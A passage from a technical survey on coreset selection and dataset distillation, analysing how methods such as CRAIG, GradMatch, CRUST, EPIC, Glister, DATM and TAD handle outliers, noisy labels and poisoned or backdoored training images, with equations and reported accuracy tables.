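| | Each point at 0 | The point at 100 |
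|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1/99 | 1 |
| Chance of selection per draw | 0.5% | 50% |
| Weight per draw | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected total weight | 1 (99 for all of them) | 1 |

About half the draws hit the outlier, but the weights bring its influence back to 1%. The full dataset has a mean of 1, and the weighted sample gives the same mean on average. Without the weights, the sample mean would be around 50.

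A faithful summary must give roughly the right loss for every possible centre, so it has to include the outlier. With the centre at 0, the true loss is 10,000, but a coreset containing only zeros gives a loss of 0, whatever their weights. The guarantee is the same whether the value of 100 is a genuine measurement or a mistake.

Sensitivity sampling is still in use. *Scalable Learning of Multivariate Distributions via Coresets* (2026) lists applications to linear, logistic, probit and Poisson regression. Sensitivity sampling is less useful for large neural networks, which can often memorise their whole training set. If, for each example, a network can fit all the others but misfit that one, every example has a sensitivity close to 1, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

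### Summaries that allow for outliers

Clustering with outliers changes the objective so that the $m$ points farthest from the centres don't count:

$$\text{cost}^{(m)}(X,C) = \min_{Y\subset X,\ |X\setminus Y| = m}\ \sum_{x\in Y}\ \min_{c\in C}\lVert x-c\rVert^{z}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of centres, $Y$ is the data left after removing $m$ points, and $z$ is 1 for k-median and 2 for k-means. In the example, setting $m=1$ removes the point at 100 and moves the best centre from 1 to 0.

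The coreset still has to contain outliers. *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces* (Huang, Li and Wu, 2026) requires it to approximate the cost for every set of $k$ centres and every outlier budget from 0 to $m$. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the coreset's size must be at least proportional to $m$.

To see why, suppose most points are at 0 and $m+1$ others are far away, all in different places. If there are two centres and both are at 0, removing $m$ points still leaves one far point, so the true cost is positive. The far points in the coreset must therefore have a total weight above $m$, or the coreset's cost would be 0. Now suppose the coreset leaves out one far point $p$, and the centres are at 0 and $p$. The true cost is 0, because the other $m$ far points can be removed. But the coreset's far points weigh more than $m$ in total and none of them is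 at $p$, so its cost is still positive. The coreset therefore can't leave out any of the $m+1$ far points.

Much of the research concerns how many further points are necessary. *Near-optimal Coresets for Robust Clustering* (2022) achieved a size that is the sum of a term proportional to $m$ and a term independent of $m$. Jiang and Lou (2025), in *Coresets for Robust Clustering via Black-box Reductions to Vanilla Case*, showed how to make an ordinary clustering coreset robust to outliers by adding a number of points that grows with $m$. Huang and colleagues have since determined the best possible size up to logarithmic factors. It is larger than researchers had conjectured, because outliers also make the rest of the data harder to summarise.

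For a dataset with 2,500 outlying poisoned samples, such a coreset may therefore have to keep thousands of outliers. The clustering algorithm later protects against them by discarding the $m$ farthest points. Ordinary classifier training has no such step, so training a classifier on the same coreset would include the poison.

### Matching the gradient

Gradient-matching methods aim to make training on the subset follow the same course as training on the full dataset. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, introduced CRAIG, which looks for the smallest subset $S$ with weights $\gamma_j$ such that, for every setting $w$ of the model,

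$$\Big\lVert G(w) - \sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,g_j(w)\Big\rVert \le \epsilon.$$

Here $g_j(w)$ is the gradient of example $j$, and $G(w)$ is the sum of the gradients over all examples in the full dataset $V$.

Finding this subset exactly is infeasible, so CRAIG minimises an upper bound on the error. If each example is represented by one member of $S$, the total error can't exceed the sum of the distances between the examples' gradients and those of their representatives:

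$$\Big\lVert G - \sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,g_j\Big\rVert \le \sum_{i\in V}\min_{j\in S}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert.$$

The examples that minimise the right-hand side are called medoids, which are real examples that lie centrally in their clusters. Each medoid's weight $\gamma_j$ is the number of examples it represents, including itself. A greedy algorithm adds whichever example reduces the sum most. With a fixed budget, it has the same 63% guarantee as Prune4ReL.

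For neural networks, CRAIG replaces the full gradient with an approximation based on the last layer, which takes less compute to calculate. With the usual loss, this approximation is the error vector $p-y$, whose length is the EL2N score. CRAIG therefore uses the direction of the error as well as its size. It selects from each class separately, and has to repeat the selection because the gradients change during training.

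For some simpler models, including logistic regression, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that training on the coreset ends close to the solution for the full dataset. In their tests, CRAIG made training up to six times faster for logistic regression and three times faster for neural networks. But if the full dataset contains a backdoor, training on the coreset approximates a solution that also contains it.

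GradMatch, which Killamsetty, S and colleagues (2021) introduced in *GRAD-MATCH*, minimises the matching error directly. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) notes that this gives a smaller error than CRAIG's upper bound. Let $A$ be a matrix with one example's gradient in each column, and $b$ the average gradient. *PICore* (2025) writes the problem as

$$\min_{x\ge 0}\ \lVert Ax-b\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in } x.$$

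The algorithm starts with a remainder equal to $b$. At each step, it picks the example whose gradient has the largest dot product with the remainder, recalculates the weights of all the examples chosen so far, and subtracts the weighted sum of their gradients from $b$ to get the new remainder. A penalty on large weights makes it less likely to rely too heavily on a single example.

This target may give a backdoor more influence than its share of the data. Suppose every gradient has length 1 and 5% of the examples are poisoned. Clean gradients point in many directions and largely cancel, so their average might have a length of only 0.1. If the poisoned gradients all point the same way, they contribute 0.05 to $b$, compared with 0.095 from the clean examples. Poisoned gradients agreed strongly in the *BackdoorBench* tests, so GradMatch could plausibly select a poisoned example and give it a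 large weight.

### One medoid for a whole cluster

The weights also make it harder to measure how much poison remains. Suppose CRAIG selects 5,000 of 50,000 images and represents all 2,500 backdoored ones with a single medoid. Only 0.02% of the selected images are poisoned, an enrichment factor of 0.004. But that one image has a weight of 2,500, so it makes up 5% of the total weight, exactly the share that the poison had before. For a weighted coreset, the poisoning rate should therefore be

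$$\frac{\sum_{j\in S\cap P}\gamma_j}{\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j},$$

where $P$ is the set of poisoned samples. This weighted rate can also be higher than the original one. Take a cluster of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. If the medoid is poisoned, it also stands in for the 900 clean images, and the poison's share of the cluster's weight rises from 10% to 100%. If the medoid is clean, the poison disappears from the coreset. Choosing the medoid at random would leave the average share unchanged, but any single selection would be all or nothing. A central example from the clean majority would usually be a better medoid, which should make the harmful outcome less likely.

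Mixed clusters of this kind are most likely once the network has learnt the trigger, because it then classifies both the poisoned images and many clean images of the target class with confidence, and all their gradients are close to zero. Multiplying such a small gradient by a large weight has little effect. But if the network starts to forget the trigger, the poisoned medoid's gradient grows, and the weight amplifies it.

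To save time, GradMatch usually reselects its subset only every few epochs. Between selections, the network trains on the same subset with the same weights, as *KAKURENBO* (2023) points out. A poisoned medoid would therefore keep its large weight until the next selection.

One heavily weighted image might not install a backdoor as well as 2,500 different ones, because the network might memorise that picture instead of learning the patch. Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison of selection rules does not settle the question, since it did not include CRAIG or GradMatch.

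### Keeping the centres of clusters

*Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* (Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec, 2020) presents CRUST, which uses medoids to avoid wrong labels. The paper starts from the Jacobian, a matrix that records how the network's output for each example depends on each weight. The Jacobian typically has a few strong directions, along which learning is fast and carries over to new data, and many weak ones, along which learning is slow and leads to overfitting. Correct labels can mostly be fitted along the strong directions, but fitting wrong labels mostly requires the weak ones. Because there are so many weak directions, the gradients of mislabelled examples spread out.

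If a network recognises birds and dogs with confidence, correctly labelled examples all have short error vectors $p-y$ and lie close together. A bird labelled "dog" has a long vector that pushes the prediction away from "bird" and towards "dog". A bird labelled "ship" has an equally long vector in a different direction. Random errors therefore scatter, but two birds both labelled "dog" will have similar vectors, so systematic mistakes could form sizeable clusters.

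CRUST groups examples by the class the network currently predicts, finds medoids within each group and weights them by cluster size. It then mixes each medoid's image and label with those of another random example from its cluster, so that a mislabelled medoid does less damage. It trains on the mixed examples and selects again at the next epoch.

The method depends on keeping the coreset fairly small. Suppose 1,000 correctly labelled images lie near one medoid, and a second medoid would bring each of them 0.05 closer on average. Adding it reduces the total distance by 50. Selecting an isolated mislabelled image 1.3 away from its nearest medoid reduces the total by only 1.3, so the greedy algorithm splits the large cluster first. Once the clusters have shrunk to about 25 images, another split reduces the total no more than the isolated image does, and wrong labels start to enter the coreset.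 This agrees with Mirzasoleiman and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, where the share of correct labels in the coreset fell as its size rose from 30% to 70% of the dataset. In this case, at least 29% of a 70% coreset must be mislabelled. The 50% coreset gave the best test accuracy, as the 30% one was too small to represent the data well.

They prove that a network trained on the coreset eventually predicts the true label of every selected example, including the mislabelled ones. The theorem assumes that the coreset closely approximates the full Jacobian and that the share of wrong labels in it is below $\delta/8$, where $\delta$ is the smallest gap between the numbers, all between −1 and 1, that represent the classes. With two classes, $\delta$ is at most 2 and the limit is 25%. With ten, $\delta$ is at most 2/9 and the limit is about 2.8%. The theorem therefore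 assumes that the selection has already removed nearly all the errors, and it doesn't cover accuracy on new images.

The experiments went well beyond these conditions. INCV is an earlier method that finds likely correct labels by cross-validation and then applies Co-teaching. With 50% coresets, test accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset and errors | Co-teaching | INCV | CRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 89.1% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
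| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 82.1% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 16.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% systematic | 84.6% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 64.0% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| Mini WebVision, real errors | 63.6% | 65.2% | 72.4% |

The mini WebVision result is the most relevant to real datasets because its 66,000 images, in 50 classes, came from Google. Systematic errors caused less trouble than the clustering argument might suggest, perhaps because most examples in each class still had the right label. If 80% of labels are wrong, at least 60% of a half-sized coreset must be mislabelled, so the theorem can't explain the 58.3% accuracy. The comparison is from 2020 and did not include re-labelling methods such as DivideMix and SOP+.

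### Dropping isolated examples

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents EPIC, a defence mainly against targeted poisoning. EPIC uses the same kind of medoids as CRAIG but discards those that represent only themselves.

To make a network misclassify one particular test image, the poisoned training images must have gradients that resemble the gradient of that test image with the attacker's label. The attacker can make only tiny changes to each image, and for most images these are too small to achieve this match. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest group of poisoned images that still made an attack work was only about 8% of the original 500 when the network was trained from scratch. It was around 90% when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, because the attacker then has far fewer gradient dimensions to match.

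These effective images start from different pictures, and during training their gradients move away from those of the rest of their class. The gradients become more similar to the test image's gradient but not to one another. This is possible because gradients have many dimensions. If two vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a third and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is only 0.09. The images don't have particularly high loss or low confidence, so difficulty scores find them less reliably.

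EPIC looks for this isolation during training:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Within each class, choose medoids in gradient space, amounting to 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.
3. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
4. Remove the medoids that have no other example assigned to them.
5. Continue training on the remaining data, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

EPIC needs no clean reference data. The main results on CIFAR-10, with at most small changes to 1% of the images in most tests, were:

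| Attack and training | Attack success without → with EPIC | Accuracy without → with EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Feature Collision, last layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor), from scratch | 78.5% → 11.6% | 94.4% → 88.3% |

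The defence lowers accuracy only slightly when the victim starts from an existing network, but more when the victim trains from scratch. In a more detailed test against Gradient Matching, choosing 10% of the data as medoids reduced attack success to 2.3% and accuracy to 92.5%. Choosing 30% reduced attack success to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. The extra removals prevented few further attacks and lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, presumably because many isolated examples are useful clean images. Rare subgroups seem particularly at risk, although the tests did not measure accuracy on them.

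Yang and colleagues also prove that training with EPIC stays close to training on the full data if removing examples changes the gradient only slightly. This supports the claim that EPIC preserves accuracy, but it does not prove that it finds the poison.

### When the poison is the crowd

A standard backdoor attack breaks the assumption that poisoned examples are isolated, because thousands of images with the same patch and label tend to have similar gradients. EPIC would keep a medoid from this group because many other examples would be assigned to it. If EPIC removed 10% of the clean images and none of the 2,500 poisoned ones, the poisoning rate would rise from 5% to about 5.5%. CRUST has a similar weakness because it treats dense clusters as a sign of correct labels and gives their medoids large weights.

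The weaker result against Sleeper Agent supports the same conclusion, although that attack is a milder test than a visible patch. It makes small changes to the training images and uses the visible trigger only at test time. Yang and colleagues describe it as the only backdoor attack to exceed a single-digit success rate on CIFAR-10 with training from scratch. That description can't apply to backdoors in general, because all eight attacks in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests succeeded at least 95% of the time without a defence.

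Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat EPIC by making effective poisons that form clusters. They expect this to take a great deal of effort for attacks that make small, invisible changes. Poisons that share a visible trigger may form a cluster with no extra effort.

### Checking against clean data

Glister uses a separate validation set to decide which training examples are useful. Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *GLISTER*, and *Data Efficient Subset Training with Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the objective as

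$$\arg\min_{S\subset D,\ |S|\le k}\ L_V\Big(\arg\min_{\theta} L_S(\theta)\Big).$$

The inner part of Glister's optimization trains a model on the subset $S$ of the training data $D$, and the outer part measures that model's loss on the validation set $V$. It approximates the best subset with a greedy search.

A single small training step shows what this objective rewards. Training on example $j$ with step size $\eta$ changes the validation loss by about

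$$-\eta\ \nabla L_V\cdot\nabla \ell_j,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that example. A correctly labelled bird usually pulls the network in the same direction as the birds in the validation set, so the loss falls. A bird labelled "dog" pulls the other way and raises it. Unlike GraNd, which measures only the size of an example's effect, this test can tell a helpful example from a harmful one.

Glister works against a backdoor only until the network learns the trigger. Before then, an image of a bird with a trigger patch and the label "aeroplane" should rank low, like any other label error. Afterwards, its gradient is close to zero, and a clean validation set contains no triggers to reveal the problem. In a clean-label attack, the image and label agree from the start, so the example may even seem helpful. Zhao and Wressnegger tested Glister on the Blend attack and rejected it as a defence.

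Setting aside a validation set also leaves less data for training. *Efficient Data Subset Selection to Generalize Training Across Models* (2024) held out 10% of the training data when it tested Glister and GradMatch, which can also match the gradient of a validation set. For CIFAR-10, that would be 5,000 images. If they were drawn at random from a dataset with 5% poison, about 250 of them would carry the trigger, and learning the backdoor would lower the validation loss. Someone would have to check the images first, and people make mistakes too, as Wei and colleagues' relabelling of CIFAR-10 showed.

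## What distillation does with wrong labels

A distilled set contains no original images, so a wrong label can affect it only by changing what the synthetic images have to reproduce. That target is usually an average over many examples, where random errors can partly cancel but systematic ones tend to add up.

### What the synthetic images have to match

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, look for a synthetic set $S$ that pulls a network's weights in the same direction as the original set $\mathcal{T}$:

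$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t),\ \nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_t)\big)\Big].$$

$L_S$ and $L_{\mathcal{T}}$ are the losses on the two sets, $D$ measures the angle between their gradients, and the average is over random starting weights $\theta_0$. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start a network with random weights.
2. For each class, draw a batch of original images with that label and a batch of synthetic images for the same class.
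3. Compute the gradient on each batch, and adjust the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer together.
4. Train the network briefly on the synthetic set and go back to step 2. After a number of rounds, start again with new weights.

The synthetic labels stay fixed during distillation. Each original image's label determines which batch it joins and which way its gradient points. A picture of a dog labelled "ship" joins the ship batch, and its gradient pushes the network towards predicting "ship". On clean CIFAR-10, training on ten synthetic images per class gave 44.9% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for ten randomly chosen original images per class and 84.8% for the full dataset.

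Distribution matching, which Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, introduced, is cheaper. It compares the average features of the original and synthetic images in each class $c$:

$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\ \sum_c\Big\lVert \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_c|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}_c}\phi(x)-\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s\in S_c}\phi(s)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\phi$ is a network that turns images into features, and it can be random and untrained. In that case the method uses the original labels only once, to sort the images into classes.

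*Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* compares longer stretches of training. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022) first trains "expert" networks on the original data and saves their weights along the way. A "student" network then starts from an expert's weights at step $t$, written $\theta^*_t$, and trains for $N$ steps on the synthetic set. The optimiser adjusts the synthetic images to reduce

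$$\frac{\lVert\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ are the student's final weights and $\theta^*_{t+M}$ are the expert's weights $M$ steps after the start. The loss is 0 if the student ends up exactly where the expert did. The original labels enter through the experts' training, so any errors that the experts memorise become part of the path that the synthetic images have to reproduce.

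*Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023), which introduced DATM, found that small synthetic sets work best when they match the early part of the training trajectory and larger ones when they match the later part. Since networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, larger synthetic sets should be more exposed to them.

The fourth approach needs the original data only at the start. Yin, Xing and Shen (2023), in *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel*, train one network on the full dataset and then work from that network alone. Its batch normalisation layers, which keep features at a steady scale, store the running mean and variance of the features over the whole dataset. Starting from random noise, the optimiser changes each synthetic image $\tilde{x}$ to minimise

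$$\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big)+\sum_l\lVert\mu_l(\tilde{x})-m_l\rVert+\sum_l\lVert\sigma^2_l(\tilde{x})-v_l\rVert .$$

The first term makes the network $f$ assign the image to the chosen class $y$. The other terms bring the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the synthetic features in each layer $l$ close to the stored values $m_l$ and $v_l$. Finally, the network relabels the synthetic images with its own class probabilities.

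The stored statistics pool all the classes, so wrong labels affect them only by changing the network's weights. The errors affect the final labels more directly. If 40% of the original labels were wrong at random, a network that had not memorised them should give a synthetic dog a probability of about 60% for "dog" and 4% for each of nine other classes, so the right class would still come first by a wide margin. If 40% of trucks were labelled "automobile", a synthetic truck would get about 40% "automobile", and the distilled set would contain the same confusion.

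Yin and colleagues found that training the original network for longer made the distilled set worse, even with ordinary labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 23.9% when they trained the network for eight times as long. With noisy labels, a short run would also leave the network less time to memorise errors.

### Why random errors partly cancel

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to calculate for distribution matching. Let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector of the images that really belong to class $k$. Suppose there are $C$ equally large classes and each label is wrong with probability $e$, with every wrong class equally likely. The images labelled $k$ then have an average of

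$$m_k=(1-e)\,\mu_k+\frac{e}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne k}\mu_j .$$

When we subtract the averages for two classes $a$ and $b$, all the other classes drop out:

$$m_a-m_b=\Big(1-e-\frac{e}{C-1}\Big)(\mu_a-\mu_b).$$

With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the factor is about 0.56, so the two averages are closer together than they should be, but the line between them still points in the same direction. Synthetic images of dogs and ships that match these averages would differ in the same way as real ones, but by less. The factor is 0.78 at a 20% error rate and 0.11 at 80%, and it reaches zero only at 90%, when the labels carry no information.

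In a real dataset the cancellation isn't exact, because it depends on which images have wrong labels. But with 5,000 images per class, the random error in an average is only about 1.4% of the spread between individual images. A random coreset doesn't average its images, so with ten per class, the network would train on about four mislabelled images in each class.

Systematic errors are concentrated in particular classes rather than spread over all the others. If cats and dogs swap 40% of their labels, the "cat" average is 60% cat and 40% dog, the "dog" average is the reverse, and the factor for that pair is only 0.2. One-way errors do less damage. If 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile" but no automobiles are labelled "truck", the "truck" average stays correct and two-sevenths of the images labelled "automobile" are trucks, so the factor is five-sevenths, or 0.71.

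Wrong labels can also change the direction of the line between two class averages. In the usual test on CIFAR-100, some images from each class are given the label of the next class in a group of five similar classes. At a 40% error rate, 60% of the images with any given label are from the right class and 40% are from the class before it. This moves each average towards a different neighbour, so the line between two averages generally no longer points in the right direction.

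The calculation applies less exactly to the other methods. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) interprets gradient matching as matching average local features, weighted by how much they affect the loss. Random errors should therefore partly cancel here too, although the weights depend on the labels. In trajectory matching, cancellation should help mainly in the early stages, before the experts have memorised individual errors.

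### How well distillation filters out errors

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild*, tested whether distillation can remove label noise. They used three methods:

- **DATM**, which matches training trajectories.
- **DANCE**, a refinement of distribution matching from *DANCE* (2024). It compares averages using a blend of an untrained network and a trained one.
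- **RCIG**, which follows the original formulation of distillation, so its target is the loss on the full dataset, wrong labels included.

They distilled CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with random label errors, testing error rates from 20% to 80% on CIFAR-10. They also tested the two CIFAR datasets with asymmetric errors, which confuse similar classes, and with labels that Wei and colleagues collected from online workers. In each case, they compared small convolutional networks trained on the distilled set with ones trained on the full noisy dataset.

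Cheng and colleagues report that all three methods beat full training once the rate of random errors was high enough. At 60% and 80% on CIFAR-10, they did so with just one synthetic image per class. With asymmetric errors, most methods did worse than full training, and only DATM matched it, provided the synthetic set was large. Distillation also worked well on the human labels when 40% were wrong, but it struggled when only 9% were. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a small synthetic set also loses information from correctly labelled examples, and this loss does more harm than the errors when there are few errors.

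*Robust Trajectory Distillation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, gives exact accuracies for the same methods on CIFAR-10. In this table, 50 images per class is 1% of the original dataset's size, and 1,000 per class is 20%.

| Wrong labels | Full noisy dataset | RCIG, 50 per class | DANCE, 50 per class | DATM, 50 per class | DATM, 1,000 per class |
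|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 76.1% | 71.5% | 71.9% | 71.7% | 81.9% |
| 40% random | 66.2% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 76.7% |
| 20% asymmetric | 80.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| 40% asymmetric | 71.1% | 63.1% | 69.5% | 64.0% | 71.4% |
| 9% human | 82.5% | 72.9% | 74.1% | 73.2% | 83.0% |
| 18% human | 79.4% | 72.4% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 81.8% |
| 40% human | 67.1% | 67.7% | 68.5% | 67.8% | 75.3% |

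These figures are less favourable to distillation than the results Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024. They wrote that fewer than 50 images per class were enough to beat full training when 20% of labels were wrong at random, but in the table all three methods are more than 4 points behind full training. They also reported that fewer than ten images per class were enough on CIFAR-100 with human labels. Chen and colleagues measured 44.4% accuracy for full training on those labels and at most 43.9% for the three methods, even with 50 images per class. Perhaps Chen and colleagues trained their full-data networks better. In the newer results, a very small distilled set beats full training on CIFAR-10 only when about 40% of the labels are wrong, either at random or through human error.

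The asymmetric results are also worse than they appear. On CIFAR-10, only five of the ten classes have asymmetric errors, so a 40% error rate in those classes means that about 20% of all labels are wrong. DATM with 1,000 images per class beats full training by 5.8 points when the same share of labels is wrong at random, but by only 0.3 points when the errors are asymmetric, as we would expect if the distilled set absorbs the confusion between similar classes.

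Some of the advantage over full training probably comes from a weak baseline, since an ordinary network eventually memorises many of the wrong labels. Liu and Du report evidence that distilled datasets mainly capture the early part of training and produce networks much like those trained on real data and stopped early. Stopping early on the full noisy dataset might therefore give some of the same benefit without distillation.

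Cheng and colleagues also suggest using distillation to estimate how many labels are wrong. If a distilled set with $n$ images for each of $C$ classes matches the accuracy of the full dataset of $N$ images, they infer that the error rate is at least $1-Cn/N$ with high probability. Their own results contradict this. On CIFAR-10 with a 60% error rate, one image per class did better than the full dataset, so the formula would put the error rate at 99.98% or more. The inference depends on a synthetic image holding no more information than a real one, but distillation is designed to pack in more.

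Results on graphs also suggest that distillation doesn't always filter out errors. *PLGC* (2026) distilled networks of linked items, some with wrong labels, then fine-tuned the resulting models on a few clean labels. Two methods that used the original labels worked well without label noise but got worse quickly as the noise increased. The paper's own method, which distils without the labels, remained stable with only about one clean label per class for fine-tuning.

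### Separating trusted and untrusted examples

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Aware Diversion for Data-Effective Distillation*, found that wrong labels reduce accuracy more as the synthetic set grows. With DATM on CIFAR-10, 40% random label errors lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 42.9% with one image per class, from 66.8% to 58.2% with ten, and from 76.1% to 61.5% with 50. They attribute this to larger sets having to match later stages of training, where wrong labels have more influence.

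Their method, Trust-Aware Diversion (TAD), changes the data that the experts learn from. It alternates between an outer loop, which separates likely correct labels from doubtful ones, and an inner loop, which tries to repair the doubtful ones:

1. Measure the loss of every original example while an expert trains, and fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses. For each example, calculate the probability $w_i$ that it belongs to the curve with the lower losses.
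2. Within each labelled class, trust the examples whose $w_i$ is above the class average. The threshold moves as training progresses, and it differs between classes because some are harder to learn.
3. Train the expert only on the trusted examples, with an extra loss term that limits the damage from any wrong labels still among them.
4. Distil a few "anchor" images per class by matching only the first part of training, such as the first four epochs, before the experts have memorised much.
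5. Compare the trusted examples with the anchors, using features from a network trained without labels. Rank the trusted examples by how close they are to the anchors of their class.
6. Give each untrusted example a new label based on its similarity to the highest-ranked trusted ones, and return it to the trusted group. Then repeat the process.

Wu and colleagues added TAD to four trajectory-matching methods and tested them on random and asymmetric errors at 20% and 40%, and on human labels with about 40% errors. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric errors and 50 images per class, TAD raised DATM's accuracy from 55.0% to 70.7%. The outer loop alone reached 65.1%, the extra loss term raised this to 67.3%, and relabelling added only the last 3.4 points. On the human labels, another trajectory-matching method improved from 60.3% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 41.8% on CIFAR-100. With one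 image per class the gains were much smaller, and on CIFAR-100 with 20% random errors one method did slightly worse with TAD.

A simpler alternative is to correct the labels before distilling. Wu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with two existing correction methods. With 40% random errors and ten images per class, the better method raised accuracy from 32.6% to 36.5%, while TAD reached 41.5%. With 20% errors, the other method often made the distilled set slightly worse, probably because it gave some images new wrong labels.

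The outer loop relies on the small-loss trick, so it could also trust backdoored samples once the network has learnt their trigger.

### Weighting examples by how the network forgets them

The method in *Robust Trajectory Distillation* doesn't discard or relabel anything. Before distillation, Chen and colleagues measure how quickly a network learns each example and how soon it later forgets it, using Maini and colleagues' second-split test. They combine the two times into a score:

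$$s_i=\lambda\,\frac{t^{\text{learn}}_i}{\max_j t^{\text{learn}}_j}+(1-\lambda)\Big(1-\frac{t^{\text{forget}}_i}{\max_j t^{\text{forget}}_j}\Big).$$

With their setting of $\lambda=0.6$, learning time counts for slightly more than forgetting time. Each example's initial weight is $1-s_i$, so examples the network learns late and forgets early have less influence on the experts.

As an expert trains, the method gradually brings in a second weight, based on the ten images whose features are most similar:

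$$W^{\text{near}}_i=1-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\text{JS}(\tilde{y}_i,\hat{y}_j).$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the given label, $\hat{y}_j$ is the network's prediction for neighbour $j$, and JS measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A bird labelled "dog" gets a low weight if the network recognises its neighbours as birds. The 100 experts give this second weight different amounts of influence, from none to almost full, which worked better than using the same amount for all.

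The distillation step then gives the student two targets. The first is the usual one, the expert's parameters from later in its training. The second is the parameters the expert reaches after a little further training on about 60% of the original examples. The method selects examples that have a high initial weight and whose weights vary little between experts. The final loss gives the first target a weight of 90% and the second 10%.

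Chen and colleagues tested random and asymmetric errors at 20% and 40%, and human labels with error rates of 9–40%. The new method's gains were largest when many labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random errors and 100 images per class, it reached 52.8% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for DATM and 39.9% for training on the full dataset. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, 9% of them wrong, and 1,000 images per class, it reached 83.4%, only 0.4 points better than DATM. DANCE was sometimes better for very small sets, reaching 68.7% on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class and 20% random errors, compared with 64.5% for the new method.

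Reweighting accounts for most of the improvement with random errors. At 40% random errors and 1,000 images per class, it raised DATM from 76.7% to 81.2%, and the second target added only 0.2 points. At 40% asymmetric errors, reweighting added 1.9 points and the second target another 1.8. The neighbour test is probably less useful for systematic errors, because an example's neighbours may have the same error.

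Both papers report results for DATM on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Wrong labels | DATM, Wu and colleagues | DATM with TAD | DATM, Chen and colleagues | Robust Trajectory Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 68.7% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 73.5% |
| 40% random | 61.5% | 71.6% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| 20% asymmetric | 62.5% | 72.4% | 71.3% | 73.6% |
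| 40% asymmetric | 55.0% | 70.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

TAD's gains are much larger, mainly because Wu and colleagues started from worse DATM results. With random errors, the two methods end up within a point of each other. The asymmetric tests differ slightly because Wu and colleagues relabelled cats as dogs but not dogs as cats, while Chen and colleagues did both. By the class-mean calculation, the one-way version is easier, which may help explain TAD's lead at 40%.

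### What happens to rare examples

The averaging that cancels random errors also dilutes rare but correct examples. If a class of 5,000 dog images includes 30 of an unusual breed, they make up 0.6% of the class average. A single synthetic image that matches this average can hardly show what makes the breed different. A larger synthetic set has room for more detail, but to capture that detail it has to match the later part of training, when the experts are also memorising wrong labels.

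Cheng and colleagues suggest that distillation may lose difficult clean examples, such as those from the smallest classes of an unbalanced dataset, but they did not test this. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 could not directly show the loss of examples from small classes, because the classes within each dataset are equally large.

The noise-resistant methods may make the problem worse. In Chen and colleagues' score, suppose the slowest example takes 50 epochs to learn and the longest-remembered one lasts 10 epochs in the second stage:

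| Example | Learnt after | Forgotten after | Initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, correct label | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 0.94 |
| Rare, correct label | 40 epochs | 10 epochs | 0.52 |
| Typical image, wrong label | 40 epochs | 1 epoch | 0.16 |

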